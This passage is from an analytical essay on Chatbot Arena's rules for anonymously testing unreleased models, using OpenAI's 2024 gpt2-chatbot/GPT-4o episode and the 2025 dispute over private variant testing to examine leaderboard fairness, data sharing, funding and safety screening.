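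More votes would only have given a more precise score for a model that the public could not download. The remedy is to enter the released version under its own name and count only its votes.

LMSYS had taken the first of these steps with GPT-4o by adding the public version on launch day, which was sensible because providers kept updating their models. In August 2024 OpenAI tested another version of GPT-4o on the Arena for a week as "anonymous-chatbot". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard with its new model*, it scored 1314 from more than 11,000 votes. That score was for the August version, so anyone still using the May version through OpenAI's API had to look for a separate entry.

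## How to judge the rules for testing unreleased models

LMSYS's rules allowed OpenAI to test its chatbots in public without naming them. Those rules, which the Arena's operators have since rewritten several times, also governed how much the public would learn about the results.

### The 2024 policy

LMSYS set out four steps for testing an unreleased model:

1. LMSYS adds the model to the Arena under a label that hides its identity.
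2. The model stays until it has enough votes for a stable score, or until the provider withdraws it.
3. LMSYS gives the provider the results privately, including the score and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.
4. LMSYS removes the model.

A model counted as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public API or service offered it. If the provider released the model during the test, LMSYS would immediately follow its procedure for public models, which was to announce the model, collect votes until its score settled, and then add it to the leaderboard.

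This wording comes from an update of 31 May 2024, more than two weeks after GPT-4o's launch, but most of it was in force during the episode. On 30 April, Willison (2024) quoted the permission for anonymous testing and the definition of an unreleased model. Around the same time, a user of the discussion site Slashdot quoted all four steps in a comment below an excerpt from the Ars Technica story about the chatbot. Neither quoted the rule about switching procedures on release, so LMSYS may have added it later.

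The commenter also wrote that LMSYS had added the whole section only the day before, the same day that, by the commenter's account, gpt2-chatbot joined the site. The company behind the site, now called Arena, dates the rules to 1 March 2024. The commenter offered no older copy of the page as proof, but LMSYS kept editing the page after it first appeared, so its original date does not show when each rule was added. If the commenter was right, LMSYS had tested at least one unreleased model, mistral-next, before it published any rules for such tests.

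### How closely LMSYS followed it

LMSYS followed most of the steps. It hid the models' identity, although a label containing "gpt2" was a strong hint. The policy did not cover hints from a provider's chief executive. LMSYS added the public version of GPT-4o under the model's own name on launch day.

The first model's removal fits the policy less well. LMSYS took it down because of traffic, which was not one of the two reasons listed in the second step. The departure was small, and understandable for a site that was running out of capacity.

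The more important departure came on 13 May, when LMSYS posted results that were supposed to be private. The chart, which LMSYS called "an internal screenshot" according to Ars Technica, showed im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot in first place. GPT-4o did not yet have a leaderboard entry under its own name. LMSYS had not broken its rule about listing, since a chart on X is not the leaderboard and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that day. But according to Gizmodo, LMSYS had told users two weeks earlier that such models were "strictly for testing". The chart gave OpenAI a record score to advertise on launch day, before the released model had a score of its own. LMSYS could have avoided this by waiting for votes on the public version.

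### The dispute over an "unstated policy"

In 2025, Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of an "unstated policy" of letting select providers test many models privately at the same time. The Arena denied this and pointed to its published rules.

Each side was partly right about whether the policy was unstated. Anyone who followed the gpt2-chatbot story knew about anonymous testing, but the 2024 policy did not mention testing many versions of one model and releasing the best. It let providers test "their unreleased models", which could mean several at once or one after another. Arena in effect conceded this gap by promising, in the same reply, that a future version would state the right explicitly. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, does so, allowing all providers to test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints".

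Whether the Arena favoured certain providers is harder to settle. Researchers at Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024. In November, they asked the organisers why one of their own models appeared so rarely, and only then learned that other companies were privately testing several variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs between January and March 2025.

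Arena answered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that providers could get tests if they asked, but weaker evidence of equal treatment. Cohere already knew about the practice by then and ran some of the tests as experiments for the paper, while a small lab that did not know it could enter five variants would have entered one.

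The Arena also defended the policy in a statement quoted by *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, saying it had designed the policy to stop providers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". New votes after release correct a lucky score over time, but they could not yet have done so on 13 May 2024, when an OpenAI employee published a score that the company's model had earned under its codename.

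### What the 2026 policy would change

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), keeps the four steps and requires at least 1,000 votes for a stable score. It also includes a rule, prompted by the 2025 dispute, on preliminary scores.

Arena first planned to mark a score as "provisional" only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. OpenAI's three chatbots would have fallen well below the ten-model threshold. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the rule adopted on 18 September 2025 is broader and covers every model that a provider tests anonymously and then releases. The score stays preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena does not specify how many that is.

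If OpenAI repeated its test today, GPT-4o could still enter the leaderboard with votes from its anonymous period, but readers would see a warning that the score might change. That warning would have been useful in 2024, when the score fell. It would not have helped people who saw only the chart on X, because the rule applies to the leaderboard and not to what Arena or a provider posts elsewhere.

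Arena could go further and discard the votes cast before a model's release. It is able to do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. However, a new model would then take longer to get a reliable score.

Another rule requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, but never against each other. Under this rule, OpenAI's two "good" chatbots could not have been matched against each other, and the company would have had to compare them through their results against public models.

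The 2026 policy also lets providers test a model openly instead of under a codename. Arena will list a model before its general release if visitors can use it in direct chat and the provider has publicly announced the early access. The provider must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks of the score's publication and give Arena access for at least 30 days. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, requires the release to be global.

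The original gpt2-chatbot would not have qualified because no company had announced it and it was gone within days, although visitors could choose it in direct chat. To use this route in 2024, OpenAI would have had to give up its anonymity.

In other respects, a provider is as free as before. It can withdraw an unreleased model at any point and never publish the result, but once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score. OpenAI could also still keep secret which model was behind each codename.

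Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. The Arena has done neither. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena said it publishes scores only for models that people can use and check. That is a fair reason to leave unreleased models off the leaderboard, but it doesn't justify hiding how many variants a provider tested. With that number, readers could estimate how much of the best score was due to luck, and the provider would reveal very little about its plans.

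### Whether a test needs a codename

A vote can be fair without a codename, because the name the site shows after a battle cannot influence a vote already cast.

The name could influence later votes. Someone who has learned how GPT-4o writes might recognise it in another battle and vote for it out of loyalty to OpenAI, or against it out of dislike. A codename only partly prevents this, because a visitor can learn the style of "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" just as easily. It does hide who made the model, but in this case the labels and Altman's posts had led many people to guess OpenAI.

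The commercial argument for codenames is better. A company may want to try a model it will never release. If the model had a public name, customers might put off buying the current one, competitors could prepare a response, and a poor result would make the news. LMArena wrote that codenames help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". Singh and colleagues, despite their criticism, accepted that there were valid reasons for anonymity before a release. Visitors also benefit from early, free access to new models.

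However, secrecy made the public's testing much less useful. Willison told Ars Technica that gpt2-chatbot was a "completely unannounced, opaque release" that had the whole internet running unscientific checks in parallel. He later added to his notes that LMSYS did document its policy on anonymous models, which answered his complaint about the site, but testers still did not know what they were testing.

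Secrecy also brought OpenAI free publicity. In *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*, Landymore wrote that a cynic would see a marketing stunt, and reported Willison's concern that a stunt would conflict with the Arena's neutrality. Lambert saw the episode as typical of OpenAI's skill at "media control and marketing" and was uneasy about large companies manipulating well-meaning academics. He found this hard to write because he admired the LMSYS team and knew the extra votes were what the site needed most.

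Much of that publicity came from how OpenAI used the codename. A duller label, with no posts from Altman, would probably have attracted far less attention. A label could also reveal the developer but not the specific model, as "mistral-next" did in an earlier test by the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mysterious gpt2-chatbot AI model baffles experts* quotes an LMSYS post that mentions this test.

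The Arena could do the same for every unreleased model by showing the maker's name after the vote but not the model's. A company could then keep most of its product plans private, though people would know it was testing something. Some later votes might reflect opinions of the company, but the Arena already takes that risk with every public model.

### Who receives the conversations

Showing the maker's name would also let visitors know who had received their questions. People normally choose which company they are writing to in direct chat, and find out after voting in an ordinary battle. People who talked to im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot were sending text to OpenAI, and the site did not show this even afterwards.

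In 2024, LMSYS committed to removing personal information before sharing data with providers. This covers the records it hands over after a test. But a provider that runs its own model must also receive each question during the test to answer it, and LMSYS made no similar commitment about those questions.

Singh and colleagues pointed out that a provider whose model runs on another company's servers is worse off, since it may have to ask the Arena for a 20% sample. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. When the researchers tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

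The rules on sharing data have also loosened. In 2024, a provider could ask for early access to conversations involving its model, but only those that LMSYS would later publish. LMSYS published just 20% of its data, to reduce the risk that developers would train their models specifically to do well on the Arena.

By mid-2025, LMArena no longer promised that the public would eventually get the same conversations. It promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July 2025, which makes the scores easier to check, but to release only some of the prompts and answers, and only with users' consent. Under the 2026 policy, Arena gives providers conversation data from tests of unreleased models "to help them improve their models", with no stated limit. A provider may therefore receive conversations that neither the public nor its competitors will see.

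### From gifts to customers

In 2024, the policy page included a question about conflicts of interest. LMSYS answered that Chatbot Arena was "only funded by gifts" of money, cloud credits or API credits, given without conditions. The Arena still depended on the companies it ranked for their models, and presumably for some of the API credits.

The mid-2025 version no longer included the question. In its introduction to the site that year, LMArena announced that it was becoming a company and had raised $100 million in seed funding, and said that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". By autumn 2026, Arena was using its changelog to explain changes in method to "the community and our customers". Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, identifies the labs on the public leaderboard as paying customers for private evaluations and counts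 more than 300 pre-release tests.

None of this shows that a customer has bought a higher score. Outsiders can check part of the calculation, because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. They could check more in 2024, when the whole platform was open source, including the website and the software that served the models, so anyone could run a copy.

Favouritism would be easier to hide in decisions about access. Arena decides how often each model appears and, when capacity is short, how many variants each provider may test. Its scoring corrects for differences in frequency, but a provider still gets more conversations when its model appears more often.

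Sacra argues that Arena's business depends on customers believing that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard. That gives Arena a strong incentive to keep the ranking honest. It has much less incentive to publish a paying customer's failed tests, which Singh and colleagues had asked it to do.

### Whether a public test is a release

Under the 2024 policy, gpt2-chatbot was an unreleased model even while anyone could select it from a menu without signing in. Taken literally, the policy's definition would have counted every model on Chatbot Arena as released, because the Arena was a public service. LMSYS evidently meant services such as Google's Bard, which it gave as an example. This narrower meaning is sensible for a leaderboard, because a ranking is of little use if readers cannot keep using the models in it.

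Someone concerned about misuse would care more about whether strangers could use the model, and how freely. By that standard, the first chatbot was closer to a release than the two that appeared only in battles, because it was open to direct chat. Arena's 2026 policy makes a similar distinction, classifying an announced model in direct chat as a "public early release" and an anonymous one as a test. But Arena made that distinction to decide which models to rank, and applying it to safety is an interpretation.

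Neither the 2024 policy nor the 2026 one requires a provider to complete any safety testing before visitors can use its model. In 2024 the site did screen conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged about 3% of users' requests as unsafe, according to the Arena's methods paper as quoted by Lambert. Checking requests can catch someone asking for something dangerous, but it reveals little about how a new model will respond to an ordinary question. The provider has to judge whether the model is ready for the public, and while a codename hides the provider's identity, outsiders do not know which company to ask about that judgement.
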